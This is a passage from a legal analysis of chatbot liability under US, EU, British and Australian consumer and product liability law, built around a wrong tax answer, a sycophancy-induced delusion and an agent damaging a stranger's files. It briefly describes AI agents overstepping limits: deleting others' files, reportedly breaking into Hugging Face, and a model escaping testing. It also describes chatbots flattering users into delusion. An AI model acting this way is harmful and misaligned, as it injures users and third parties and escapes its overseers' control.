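People with the same complaint can also file many arbitration claims at once. If 25 or more claimants with the same or similar lawyers file within 90 days, OpenAI's rules require the arbitration company to group the claims into batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator and one hearing. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), a federal appeals court refused to enforce rules for mass claims against Ticketmaster, partly because the outcomes of a few early cases would have bound later claimants. Courts are more likely to enforce OpenAI's rules, since every batch gets its own hearing.

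### Injuries, strangers and advertisements

A disclaimer can remove a warranty because a warranty is part of the contract, but the duty not to injure people with a defective product comes from tort law. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), a man crashed his new car when the brakes failed. The dealer's contract limited its liability to replacing defective parts, but the California Supreme Court let him sue the dealer in strict liability. Under Section 18 of the American Law Institute's newer Restatement, disclaimers and caps do not bar or reduce product liability claims when a new product harms a person.

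The protection is weaker if a court decides that the chatbot is a service. Gyms and ski resorts routinely have customers waive negligence claims, and courts often enforce the waivers. California makes exceptions for gross negligence and for essential services such as hospitals. The choice between "product" and "service" may therefore matter more here than in proving a design defect. Courts also expect a company to be clear when it limits liability for its own negligence. Anthropic names negligence and strict liability in its American terms, while OpenAI names neither.

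The stranger whose computer system the chatbot damaged never agreed to the terms, so neither the disclaimer nor the cap binds him. If the subscriber was using Claude, though, Anthropic could demand that she repay whatever it owed him. Anthropic holds American consumers responsible for every action Claude takes for them and requires them to reimburse the company for any resulting claims. The demand might fail, because courts tend to read such clauses narrowly when a company wants someone else to pay for its own negligence. OpenAI and Google ask only businesses for this kind of reimbursement.

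A company cannot excuse a deceptive advertisement merely by adding "as is" to its terms. In *Williams v. Gerber Products* (2008), a federal appeals court held that an accurate ingredient list did not excuse misleading pictures of fruit on the front of a snack package. Prominent warnings can still help a provider, because someone who has read one is harder to deceive. Fortnow and Kim cite research showing that some courts have rejected fraud claims by people who signed a disclaimer, reasoning that they should have read it.

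### Should form contracts displace the ordinary rules?

Fortnow and Kim propose making most of these terms unenforceable until legislators write specific rules for AI. A provider could still enforce the provisions that license its software and govern how people use it, but the rest would count only as company policy. Product liability would apply to every AI system, and the Code's sales rules would apply to AI products and, where appropriate, to services.

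Their main reason is that users neither read nor negotiate these terms. They cite a study in which more than 95% of participants did not read a contract. They also describe how Facebook and Google used their terms to fend off or delay lawsuits over online tracking while the law was still unclear. They expect AI companies to do the same.

These objections apply to nearly all consumer software. Google disclaims warranties for its spreadsheet program, Google Sheets, in much the same words. Fortnow and Kim reply that Sheets rarely miscalculates, while ChatGPT makes significant errors, generates its own content and can cause harm that the user did not intend. The same disclaimer therefore leaves a chatbot user with more risk. This is a good argument for restricting disclaimers on unreliable products, but it does not explain why the rule should cover only AI.

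The best objection to their proposal is that subscribers with low-stakes questions would pay to insure those with high-stakes ones. A provider charges $20 a month whether the subscriber wants a limerick or advice on selling a business. If one subscriber in 100 lost $3,000 a year because of wrong answers and the provider had to pay, claims would add $30 to the yearly cost of every subscription, an eighth of its $240 price. If eight in 100 had such losses, claims would use up the entire $240. Providers might then stop offering free accounts, which bring in no fees to cover claims. The user is also usually the only one who knows how much depends on an answer, and she can decide whether to check it.

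This argument is persuasive for the tax credit if an ordinary person could realistically have checked the answer. It is much weaker for the delusion, because weeks of flattery may damage the judgment she would need to protect herself. It does not apply to the stranger, who got no discount and had no answer to check.

The providers' own contracts also weaken the argument that low prices justify weak terms, because paying customers get the same terms as free users. Anthropic tells American users that it would not offer its services on these terms without the limits on its liability, yet it serves British consumers while accepting uncapped liability for negligent injury. The comparison is imperfect, because American juries can award far larger damages than British judges usually do. But it suggests that providers could afford a compromise that lets them cap liability for financial losses users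 could have prevented by checking, but not for injuries or harm to third parties. American law already comes close to this for products, so users have the least protection when a court classifies their chatbot as a service.

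## What quality must a chatbot have under European, British and Australian consumer contracts?

An American subscriber has an implied warranty under Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code only if a court accepts that the chatbot is a good, and the provider can usually disclaim that warranty. European consumers mostly avoid both problems. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Digital Content Directive, sets a minimum quality for both digital content and digital services. Under its Article 22, a contract term that takes this protection away does not bind the consumer. EU countries have applied these rules through their own laws since January 2022. Britain and Australia also guarantee consumers a minimum quality, but how the chatbot is classified still matters in both countries.

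### Which chatbots the directive covers

A digital service includes any service that lets a consumer create, process, store or access data in digital form, which describes a chatbot well. The directive's recitals (the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law) mention software used over the internet. National law decides whether the contract is a sale, a rental or a service, but the directive's quality rules apply in every case.

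The Digital Content Directive covers a chatbot app downloaded onto a phone. If a chatbot comes with a toy that cannot work without it, a companion directive on the sale of goods applies instead. A company therefore can't avoid the quality rules by selling the device and the subscription separately, as it might under the American sales code.

The directive also covers free users who provide personal data instead of paying, unless the company uses the data only to supply the service or to meet legal requirements. A free user whose conversations help train later models probably qualifies, because conversations with chatbots often contain personal data and training a future model is not necessary to supply the current service. A free user who opts out of training has a weaker case.

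The directive does not protect business customers, although countries may extend it to them. It also excludes contracts whose main subject is professional advice, such as legal services. A general chatbot subscription is hard to describe as a contract for professional advice, even if the chatbot answers tax questions, because it also covers requests for poems and recipes. If OpenAI argued that a tax answer was professional advice, that would also be hard to reconcile with its position in the Nippon Life case that ChatGPT has no legal knowledge or skill.

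### What the contract promises and what users may expect

Article 7 requires the service to match the contract, which lawyers call subjective conformity. This adds little for chatbots because providers promise almost nothing about quality in their terms. The service must also suit a particular purpose, but only if the consumer stated the purpose by the time of the contract and the company accepted it. This test is harder for consumers to meet than the American warranty of fitness, for which it is enough that the seller had "reason to know" the purpose.

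Objective conformity, under Article 8, matters more because it doesn't depend on what the company chose to promise. The service must be fit for the purposes for which people normally use such services, and it must have the qualities that are normal for them and that consumers may reasonably expect. Advertising counts toward those expectations, and a company that wants to exclude a public statement because it could not have influenced the purchase must prove that it couldn't. American courts disagree about who has this burden of proof.

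A paid service must match any trial version the company offered beforehand. If a provider let people try a strong model and then gave subscribers a weaker one, it would probably be in breach.

The service must conform for the whole subscription, and the provider must supply the updates needed for that. Someone who subscribed in January can therefore complain about the model she used in June. She has no general right to every better model released later, because the directive requires only the latest version available when she signed up, and the parties can agree on an older one.

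### Is "may make mistakes" enough?

Article 8(5) lets a company supply something below the objective standard if, when the contract is made, it specifically informs the consumer that a particular characteristic falls short and she accepts this "expressly and separately". According to the recitals, ticking a box or pressing a button can be enough for this acceptance.

The notice under ChatGPT's text box probably fails both conditions. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" does not identify a particular characteristic, such as unreliable answers about tax. Users do nothing to accept the notice, and clicking "agree" on the terms as a whole is not separate acceptance.

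Providers can reasonably reply that they may not need Article 8(5). If occasional errors are normal for chatbots and consumers expect them, a chatbot that sometimes errs meets the objective standard, so there is no shortfall for the consumer to accept. According to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*, the Chinese company DeepSeek made a similar point to Italy's competition authority, arguing that hallucinations are unavoidable for every company in the field.

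This reply works for a low error rate, but not for every rate. A company whose chatbot guesses far more often than its competitors' chatbots cannot claim that this is normal. The notice can also do little to lower what users may reasonably expect. If a vague warning were enough, companies would never need the separate acceptance that Article 8(5) requires. According to the recitals, the objective standard exists partly to protect consumers from contracts that set very low standards.

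A provider could also easily comply with Article 8(5) by adding a box to the sign-up page in which the user accepts that the chatbot often answers tax questions wrongly. Few people would read it carefully, but it would at least show them which answers to check.

### Proof, remedies and changes to the model

The directive only partly eases the consumer's burden of proof. Under Article 12, the provider must prove that a continuous service conformed during the contract. The recitals add that the consumer must still provide evidence of a fault, but need not prove when it arose. With a chatbot, the main dispute will usually be whether a wrong answer counts as a fault.

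The remedies come in a fixed order under Article 14:

1. The provider must first bring the service into conformity, free of charge and within a reasonable time, unless this is impossible or disproportionately expensive.
2. If that fails, or the fault is serious enough, the consumer can choose between a lower price and ending the contract.
3. A paying consumer can't end the contract over a minor fault, but the provider has to prove that the fault is minor. A free user can leave even over a minor fault, since she has no price to reduce.

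These remedies work better for a broken app than for a bad answer. A provider can correct what its chatbot says about a tax credit, but this does not help someone who has already missed the deadline. If she ends the contract, she gets back only what she paid for the period when the service did not conform, plus anything she paid in advance.

To recover larger losses, consumers must claim damages, which Article 3(10) leaves to national law. The recitals say that compensation should, as far as possible, put consumers in the position they would have been in if the service had conformed, and that every member state already recognizes a right to damages. But national rules differ, for example on whether a company must pay when it was not at fault. Injury claims may also fall under separate product liability rules, which the EU has recently rewritten.

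Article 19 restricts changes to a service during a subscription. If a change goes beyond what conformity requires, the contract must allow it and give a valid reason, and the provider must tell users clearly and charge them nothing extra. If the change makes the service noticeably worse for a user, she can end the contract without charge within 30 days, unless the provider lets her keep the old version. A company that replaces a chatbot's model without telling users, while keeping the same name, would therefore often be in breach, even though chatbot providers reserve the right in their terms to make changes without notice.

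This rule could in principle discourage providers from making their chatbots less sycophantic, because some users like the flattery and would call the new version worse. But Article 19's conditions do not apply to changes that conformity requires, and a provider must correct flattery that is bad enough to breach the objective standard.

### Britain: satisfactory quality, for those who pay

The UK's *Consumer Rights Act 2015* has separate chapters for goods, digital content and services. Digital content must be of satisfactory quality, judged by what a reasonable person would expect given the description, the price and the company's public statements. A service such as internet access is usually judged by whether the company used reasonable care and skill, so a consumer may have to prove that the company was careless.

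A chatbot is probably digital content. According to the government's explanatory notes to the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* (2015), digital content includes software that runs mostly on a company's own servers, and even content that a service produces for one customer, such as a website design.

Section 39 may also settle whether the quality standard applies to each answer or to the chatbot as a whole, which American law leaves open. It covers a "processing facility", which receives digital content from the consumer and sends digital content back. A chatbot fits this description closely. The quality rules apply to everything the facility transmits "on each occasion", so a British subscriber can argue that every answer has to be satisfactory.

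The provider would reply that a reasonable person does not expect perfection for £20 a month. The notes partly support this, since they accept that complex software normally has some bugs and that people expect less of a 69p app than of one costing £5.99. But they are discussing minor defects, and a false answer that costs someone a tax credit is not minor.

Under the Act, the quality of digital content can include its fitness for "all the purposes" for which such content is usually supplied. This makes it harder to rely on the reasoning in *Hardwick*, a case about poultry feed in which fitness for one use was enough.

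British law is more lenient than the EU directive about warnings. A fault does not count if the company specifically drew it to the consumer's attention before the contract, even if she did not separately accept it. A fault also does not count if she tried the product first and a reasonable examination would have revealed it. Many subscribers start with a free account, so a provider could argue that they already knew the chatbot makes mistakes. But a trial does not reveal false answers that sound confident.

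Free users have much less protection. The quality rules do not cover people who pay only with their data, although ministers have the power to extend the rules to them. A free user can still claim if the chatbot damages her device or files because the company was careless.

A free user who has no claim under consumer contract law may have to rely on negligence. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an expert legal panel, published a statement on AI harms in July 2026. Stevens & Bolton note that it is not binding. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, a company may be liable for a chatbot's false statement if it adopted, authorised or held out the output. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* adds that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms. However, developers can easily foresee that a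 chatbot might give wrong tax advice.

### Australia: old guarantees and a review of AI

Australian law also has different guarantees for goods and services. Goods must be of acceptable quality, which includes doing what people commonly use them for. Services must be fit for their purpose, and the company must provide them with due care and skill. The statute counts computer software as goods. In a 2016 case against Valve, which runs an online games store, the Federal Court held that this includes software supplied over the internet, but that data other than programs may fall outside the definition. A chatbot on a website is hard to classify because the user receives text while the program stays with the provider.

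The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) acknowledged this uncertainty but found the law "generally well adapted" to AI. It rejected a separate, British-style category for digital products for lack of evidence that the existing categories were failing. It preferred to clarify the definition of goods and publish more guidance.

Some people the Treasury consulted pointed out that consumers have no clear idea how well an AI product should perform. The Treasury expects this problem to shrink as the market matures and courts decide cases. That seems optimistic for chatbots, because people could come to expect little of them and few disputes reach a court. In a 2023 survey that the review cites, 31% of consumers who had recently acted on a problem with a purchase still hadn't had it resolved. The government plans to penalize businesses that refuse the remedies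 they owe.

Unlike the EU and British rules, the Australian guarantees also generally cover business purchases under A$100,000. In the review's example, a small firm pays $1,000 a month for a customer service chatbot that misleads its customers. The firm is liable to those customers, but it may recover its losses from the supplier if the malfunction breached the guarantee of fitness.

The review also concluded that Australians have similar protection to Europeans, and sometimes better, partly because Europeans can generally complain only about faults that appear within two years. This Australian advantage largely disappears for chatbots, because Article 11 of the directive makes a provider liable for the whole length of a continuous subscription.

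### Has anyone enforced these rules against a chatbot?

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on a chatbot's quality under the Digital Content Directive, the British Act or the Australian guarantees. The closest cases are Italian and were brought under a different law, the ban on unfair commercial practices. On April 30, 2026, the Italian Competition Authority (2026) closed investigations into DeepSeek, the French company Mistral and NOVA AI, an app that gives access to several chatbots. It had examined whether they properly warned users about hallucinations.

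DeepSeek's only notice in the chat window had been "AI-generated, for reference only", in English even when the conversation was in Italian. The authority considered this too vague, according to ECC-Net Italia's *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on hallucinations*. The companies agreed to put permanent warnings in Italian under the chat window and to warn people before they register or pay. DeepSeek also promised to invest in reducing hallucinations. The authority made no finding of infringement. It imposed no fines, according to The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*.

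These cases support the view that a bare notice is not enough, but they do not help much with Article 8(5). The new warnings are still general, telling users that answers may be unreliable and should be checked, and the authority's announcement does not mention separate acceptance. If such warnings become universal, providers will also find it easier to argue that consumers expect errors.

In March 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance titled *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, which tells businesses that they are responsible if an AI agent they use breaks the law. The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, according to Ashurst's *Free agent?*. The guidance is for businesses that use agents to deal with customers and does not set an accuracy standard for chatbots.

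### The missed tax credit

| | EU | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality standard | What is normal and what consumers may reasonably expect | What a reasonable person would find satisfactory | Acceptable quality for goods; care, skill and fitness for services |
| Main remedies | Correction, then a lower price or ending the contract | Repair or replacement, then a lower price | Depends on how serious the failure is; a major one allows a refund |
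| Route to the $3,000 | Damages under national law | Damages for breach of contract | Compensation for breach of a guarantee or for misleading conduct |

In an EU country, as in America, the subscriber would need more than one wrong answer to show that the whole service was substandard. Even if she proved that it had been substandard for a full year, she could recover at most $240 under the directive itself. Whether she could recover the $3,000 would depend on her country's law of damages.

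In Britain she could argue under section 39 that this particular answer was unsatisfactory. The price reduction for one bad answer would be about two cents. In the notes' example, when one film in a monthly subscription fails to stream, the customer gets back only that film's share of the price. She could also claim damages for a foreseeable loss that the breach caused and that she could not reasonably have avoided. The provider could not force a claim of this size into arbitration, because British law treats arbitration clauses as unfair to consumers for claims below £5,000.

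In Australia, the guarantees for services would probably help her less. She would have to prove a lack of care, or that the chatbot was unfit for a purpose she had told the company about, and she may not have mentioned her taxes before subscribing. The ban on misleading conduct looks more promising because a company can break it even if it acts honestly and reasonably. Some businesses told the Australian Treasury that this was too harsh when AI hallucinates, but Treasury saw no reason in its review to change the rule.

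For this claim, she would need the saved conversation, the tax rules and evidence that she would have claimed the credit if the chatbot had answered correctly. She would not have to explain how the model works. The provider would point to its notice and argue that its statements, taken together, did not mislead her. A court would have to decide whether a general warning in small type outweighs a specific answer that expressed no doubt.

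## What does the EU's new product liability directive change?

European contract law mostly entitles a chatbot user to a correction or a refund, and only from the company she has a contract with. A person injured by a chatbot needs more than that, and may have no contract. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for certain kinds of harm from defective products, even if they were not negligent. It covers products that reach the EU market from December 9, 2026.

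The directive replaces one from 1985, which defined a product as "all movables" plus electricity (quoted in *VI v KRONE*, Court of Justice of the European Union, 2021). That definition did not mention software. Mantrov (2023), in *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered*, concluded that a program's developer was not liable under the old rules, even if a fault in a heating appliance's software burned down a house.

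### Software counts as a product

The new definition of a product includes software. According to the recitals in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), this covers AI systems, whether they run on the user's device or over the internet. American courts, by contrast, still disagree about whether something without physical form can be a product.

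But they kept services outside the directive, so a provider can still argue that its chatbot is a service. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) proposes a test based on who mainly uses the software. Software that a company offers to consumers as a tool is a product, but if the company uses the software itself to deliver something else, the consumer is buying a service. The Institute, an independent body of legal experts, thinks a companion chatbot would clearly be a product. A general-purpose chatbot should be one too, because the user decides what to do with it. An accountant who uses a chatbot to prepare a client's tax return is providing a service.

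If a court called the chatbot a service anyway, the claimant could argue that the model behind it is a separate product. In *Veedfald* (2001), a hospital made a defective fluid for preparing a kidney for transplant. The EU Court of Justice treated the fluid as a product even though the operation was a service. The Institute doubts that this reasoning works when the software and the service are closely interwoven, as they are in a chatbot. The claimant could also argue that the online chatbot is a component of the app through which people use it, but the Institute is unsure about that argument too.

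Free users have the same protection as subscribers, because the directive covers products that a business supplies "free of charge". The directive exempts free and open-source software, but only if the developer works outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who posts a model online is therefore not liable, and in principle neither is a nonprofit. The exemption does not apply if the supplier charges for the software, or collects personal data for anything beyond improving its security, compatibility or interoperability. It is less clear whether the exemption applies when an AI company gives a model away to attract customers for its paid products. If a company builds a volunteer's model into its own chatbot, the company is liable for the model's defects.

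An injured person can claim from several companies. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as the large American providers are, she can also sue its importer or authorized representative. If a chatbot app runs on another company's defective model, she can recover the full amount from either company. This goes further than the *Garcia* order, which only allowed a claim against Google as a component maker to proceed. The model's developer can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the app's design or from the app maker's instructions, such as one to pose as a doctor.

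### Which losses count

The directive covers three kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health"
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data, unless the owner uses the data for work

Psychological harm must affect the victim's general health, and the recitals also require medical certification. The European Law Institute therefore excludes anxiety and negative feelings that do not reach this threshold. Bloomberg Law's *EU’s New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* gives the example of a chatbot that induces a user to harm herself. A successful claimant recovers all resulting financial losses, such as medical bills and lost income, as well as compensation for pain and suffering if her country's law allows it.

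The directive covers property used for both work and private purposes, but not data used for both. If a chatbot ruins a laptop that its owner uses for work and family photos, he can claim for the laptop but not for any files he used even partly for work. Legislators excluded those files because they feared too many lawsuits. He also cannot claim for files that he can restore from a backup at no cost. If the chatbot leaks his files instead of destroying them, he has to rely on data protection law.

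The directive does not impose liability for pure economic loss, and American product liability law ordinarily does not either. The European Law Institute gives the example of investment software that loses its user's money.

Only individuals can claim, but an insurer that has paid for someone's treatment can take over that person's claim. This could matter a great deal, since public or private insurers pay most hospital bills in Europe and can afford expert witnesses more easily than a patient can.

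### When is a chatbot defective?

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge this by what the public at large may expect, not by what the victim expected. The test concerns safety rather than usefulness, so a chatbot is not defective merely because it writes bad poems.

Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, its reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning and the needs of its intended users. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as the predictable behavior of children. A provider whose terms prohibit medical questions therefore can't ignore that people ask them.

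Warnings protect providers less under the directive than in contract law. According to the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes may affect what the public expects of its answers, but it does not excuse a dangerous design.

Releasing a better product does not by itself make an older one defective. A provider that launches a model that flatters users less is not admitting that the previous one was unsafe. A claimant could still cite the new model as evidence of what the public may now expect.

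Under the recitals, a court may also treat a product as defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. A chatbot's users all share the same few models, so one successful claim could in principle make many others easier. The provider would answer that a model may behave dangerously in one conversation and safely in another. The recital's example, life-sustaining medical devices, also suggests that legislators intended a narrower use.

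### Is a harmful answer information or a malfunction?

Recital 13 could take much of this protection away from chatbot users. It states that information is not a product, so the directive does not cover the contents of media files or e-books. Although a chatbot is software, most of what people get from it is information.

The leading case concerns a column on herbal medicine that the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung* published on December 31, 2016. The column recommended applying grated horseradish for two to five hours to treat rheumatic pain, when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the newspaper was not a defective product, according to its press release *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). The Court reasoned that defectiveness depends on a product's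 inherent characteristics, whereas the advice was a service that the paper merely carried and concerned neither the presentation nor the use of the newspaper. The reader could still bring other claims, for example for negligence.

Mantrov agrees with the ruling and points out that the publisher might have been liable if the ink had caused the rash. He leaves open how the ruling would apply to devices that contain digital content. Machnikowski's *Product Liability for Information products?* (2022) accepts the result but not all of the Court's arguments.

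A chatbot provider can build a good defense on this case. Suppose a user asks about horseradish and the chatbot answers "two to five hours". She believes the same false advice as the newspaper's reader and gets the same rash. It seems odd to hold the provider strictly liable when the publisher is not. Mantrov also expected the draft of the new directive to treat an electronic newspaper like a printed one. Recital 13 describes software as able to cause damage "through its execution", which fits a program that crashes a car better than one that displays a false sentence.

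The claimant can reply that in *KRONE* someone else wrote the advice, and the newspaper that carried it did not cause the error. A chatbot composes its own answers, so its tendency to get them wrong is an inherent characteristic of the software. The claimant can add that the recital's examples, media files and e-books, are finished before anyone opens them, while a chatbot's answer is generated when the program runs.

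Other recitals support the claimant. One lists live traffic data for a navigation system and a service that monitors a person's health as possible components of a product. Another uses a smoke alarm to show that a safety device can be defective because it fails to do its job. All three work by informing people. If faulty information could never make a product defective, these examples would make little sense. The directive's coverage of psychological harm would also achieve much less for chatbot users, because chatbots cause such harm mainly through words.

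A provider could argue that a chatbot is more like a newspaper than a smoke alarm because it passes on claims about everything rather than measuring one thing, but this difference in range doesn't change how the harm comes about. The exclusion of information appears only in a recital, which is not binding by itself, while the binding definition of a product includes software without that exception. However, the Court uses recitals to interpret EU laws, and *KRONE* interpreted a definition that the new directive largely keeps.

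The claimant has the better argument, at least when she complains about how the chatbot behaves. If a chatbot searches the web, finds the horseradish column and repeats it accurately, it is doing roughly what the newspaper did. If the column says minutes and the chatbot changes this to hours, the software has made the error. Weeks of flattery from a chatbot are even less like *KRONE*, because no columnist wrote the flattery. When a chatbot acts as an agent and deletes files, its commands do not give anyone information.

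Treating a chatbot's answers as part of the software would not make providers liable for every false answer. The claimant would still have to prove that the chatbot was unsafe and that it caused a kind of damage the directive covers. The European Law Institute expects causation to be difficult to prove where the software only prompted a person to make a harmful decision. These requirements limit liability more sensibly than a rule that exempts chatbots whenever they cause harm through words. Only the Court of Justice can settle for the whole EU whether answers count as part of the software, and only after a national court refers a case to it.

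### Evidence and presumptions

In many European countries, people who sue a company have far less access to its internal documents than they would in the United States. Article 9 of the new directive narrows this gap. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must, at her request, order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court can require the company to compile new documents and present them in an understandable form. In a chatbot case, she might ask for the provider's own tests of how often the model flatters users, and for records of changes to the model. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. The provider can request evidence too, which might include the rest of her chat history.

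The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But under Article 10 the court presumes a defect in any of three situations:

1. The company fails to disclose the evidence it was told to disclose.
2. The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that was meant to prevent this kind of damage.
3. An obvious malfunction caused the damage.

The directive's recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. A chatbot that fluently agrees with a delusion is not obviously malfunctioning, although an agent that deletes a stranger's files might be.

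If the claimant has established a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage when the damage is typical of such defects. Courts are supposed to judge what is typical mainly from similar cases. Few cases so far involve chatbots, so this presumption will probably help later claimants more than the first ones.

Another presumption seems designed with AI in mind. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after the company discloses evidence, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI works or why that makes the case hard to prove. Judges decide case by case whether the difficulty is excessive, so results may vary between countries. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

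The presumption about safety rules depends on which rules are in force, so delays to the EU's AI Act weaken it. Enforcement of the Act's rules and new transparency requirements began on August 2, 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). But a package of amendments, the AI omnibus, delayed a core part of the Act, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. That part requires makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to manage risks and keep automatic records. A claimant can't rely on a breach of duties that do not yet apply. The directive's recitals mention missing records as a ground for presuming a defect, so she can't use that ground yet either.

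The delay matters less to people harmed by general-purpose chatbots than to people harmed by specialized products built on the same models, because general-purpose chatbots are usually not high-risk systems under the Act. Both groups can still rely on the other presumptions, and a court can still find a product unsafe when no specific rule applies to it. The transparency requirements that already apply will not help much, because a chatbot can harm users even if its provider tells them they are talking to a machine.

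### Defenses and contract terms

Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. Article 11 removes this defense if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. A provider that runs a chatbot on its own servers therefore can't avoid liability by arguing that the model was safe at launch and became sycophantic only after an update. A provider has less control over a model that people have downloaded, although it might still be able to supply updates.

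A manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, regardless of what the company knew. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product, the defect must have been undiscoverable throughout that period. The defense looks hopeless for hallucination and sycophancy, which researchers already measure. It is more plausible for behavior that first appears in a new model. Even then, according to the recitals, a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior. EU countries may abolish this defense for specific types of products or keep existing laws that exclude it.

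The provider may owe less if the victim was partly at fault. It does not owe less because somebody else contributed to the damage.

Article 15 prevents companies from limiting or excluding their liability to the injured person by contract, so the "as is" clauses and liability caps in chatbot terms have no effect on these claims. EU countries may not cap liability either.

### Models released before December 9

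The new directive originally applied to products released after December 9, 2026, while the old one covered those released before that day, so neither covered products released on December 9. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this by changing the wording to "after 8 December".

A chatbot's release date is harder to determine than a car's. Each car leaves the factory as a separate item with its own date, but an online chatbot has no separate copies. If everything a company offers under one name counts as one product, then OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and the new directive might never apply to it. That would defeat much of the purpose of including online software. It makes more sense to treat each new model as a new product, even if the name stays the same.

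The directive's recitals treat a substantially modified product as new from the moment of the modification, whether the change comes from an update or from the AI system's continuous learning. Product Law Perspective (2026), a law blog, interprets this to mean that a later update can bring an older product under the new directive. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

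If a provider released a model in November 2026 and has not changed it since, the old directive still governs an injury in 2028. The same is true if the provider made only a minor correction in January 2027. An update that lets the chatbot control users' computers would probably bring the model under the new directive, because it creates a new hazard, unless the provider had planned for it in the original risk assessment. An update that makes the chatbot more flattering is harder to classify. It may increase the risk, but the provider could say that it had always expected to adjust the chatbot's tone. Providers therefore have a reason to write broad risk assessments, though a danger they predicted in writing could also be used against them in court.

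The problem should shrink as providers replace their older models. It will not disappear quickly, because people may sue up to ten years after a product's release, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. They must also sue within three years of learning about the damage, the defect and who is responsible.

EU countries have until December 9 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A directive does not by itself create duties for private companies, so a claimant in a country that missed the deadline would have to rely on existing national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can. The claimant might also be able to sue the government for her loss. The rules a country adopts may not be stricter or more lenient than the directive unless the directive allows it.

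### The three losses

The subscriber gets nothing under the directive for the missed tax credit because her $3,000 loss is purely economic. This is true whether the answer counts as information or a malfunction. She has to rely on contract law.

Her hospital treatment is a much better fit. A delusion that a doctor has diagnosed and treated is medically recognized damage, and her complaint concerns the chatbot's behavior over weeks. She could ask for the provider's tests for sycophancy and argue that the public is entitled to expect a chatbot not to reinforce signs of psychosis. She would not need to prove negligence or, as in many American states, a reasonable alternative design. Causation would still be the hardest part, but if the court found it excessively difficult to prove, she would only need to show that the chatbot was a likely cause. The provider might argue that she was at fault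 for ignoring friends who told her to get help, but that argument is weak if the chatbot had already damaged her judgment.

The stranger needs no contract, and the provider can't use the subscriber's careless instructions to reduce what it owes him. His result depends mainly on what the agent damaged:

| What the agent damaged | Can the stranger claim? |
|---|---|
| His home computer | Yes |
| Family photos without a backup | Yes, for the resulting financial loss |
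| A laptop he uses for work and at home | Yes, for the laptop |
| Files he uses partly for work | No |
| A system belonging to his company | No |

Companies cannot claim compensation under the new directive, which leaves a large gap because they own many valuable computer systems. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face could not have claimed compensation under the directive even if it had already applied.

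Article 15 also protects only the injured person. It does not stop a provider from compensating an injured third party and then demanding the money from the subscriber under its terms of service, although a European court might well find such a term unfair to a consumer.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have filled some of these gaps. It covered claims based on negligence, which remain a matter of national law. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on October 6, 2025, because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between the European Parliament and the Council, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

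The proposal would have helped claimants prove causation. According to *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), they would have had to show that the defendant broke a relevant law, that its negligence had probably influenced the AI's output, and that the output had led to the damage. The court would then have presumed the link between the negligence and the output. This would have been of limited use to the subscriber with the tax credit, who would first have had to find a law that the provider broke by letting its chatbot give a wrong answer. Companies whose systems an agent damaged might have benefited more.

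The European Parliament debated whether to revive such rules in October 2026. Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes. The new Product Liability Directive already treats software much like a charger when individuals are injured. Van Sparrentak's proposal goes further than the directive because she also wants liability for harm during testing and development. Under Article 11, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, so a model that escapes from a test could damage a stranger's computer without creating a claim under the directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also describes testing as one of the main issues in the renewed debate.

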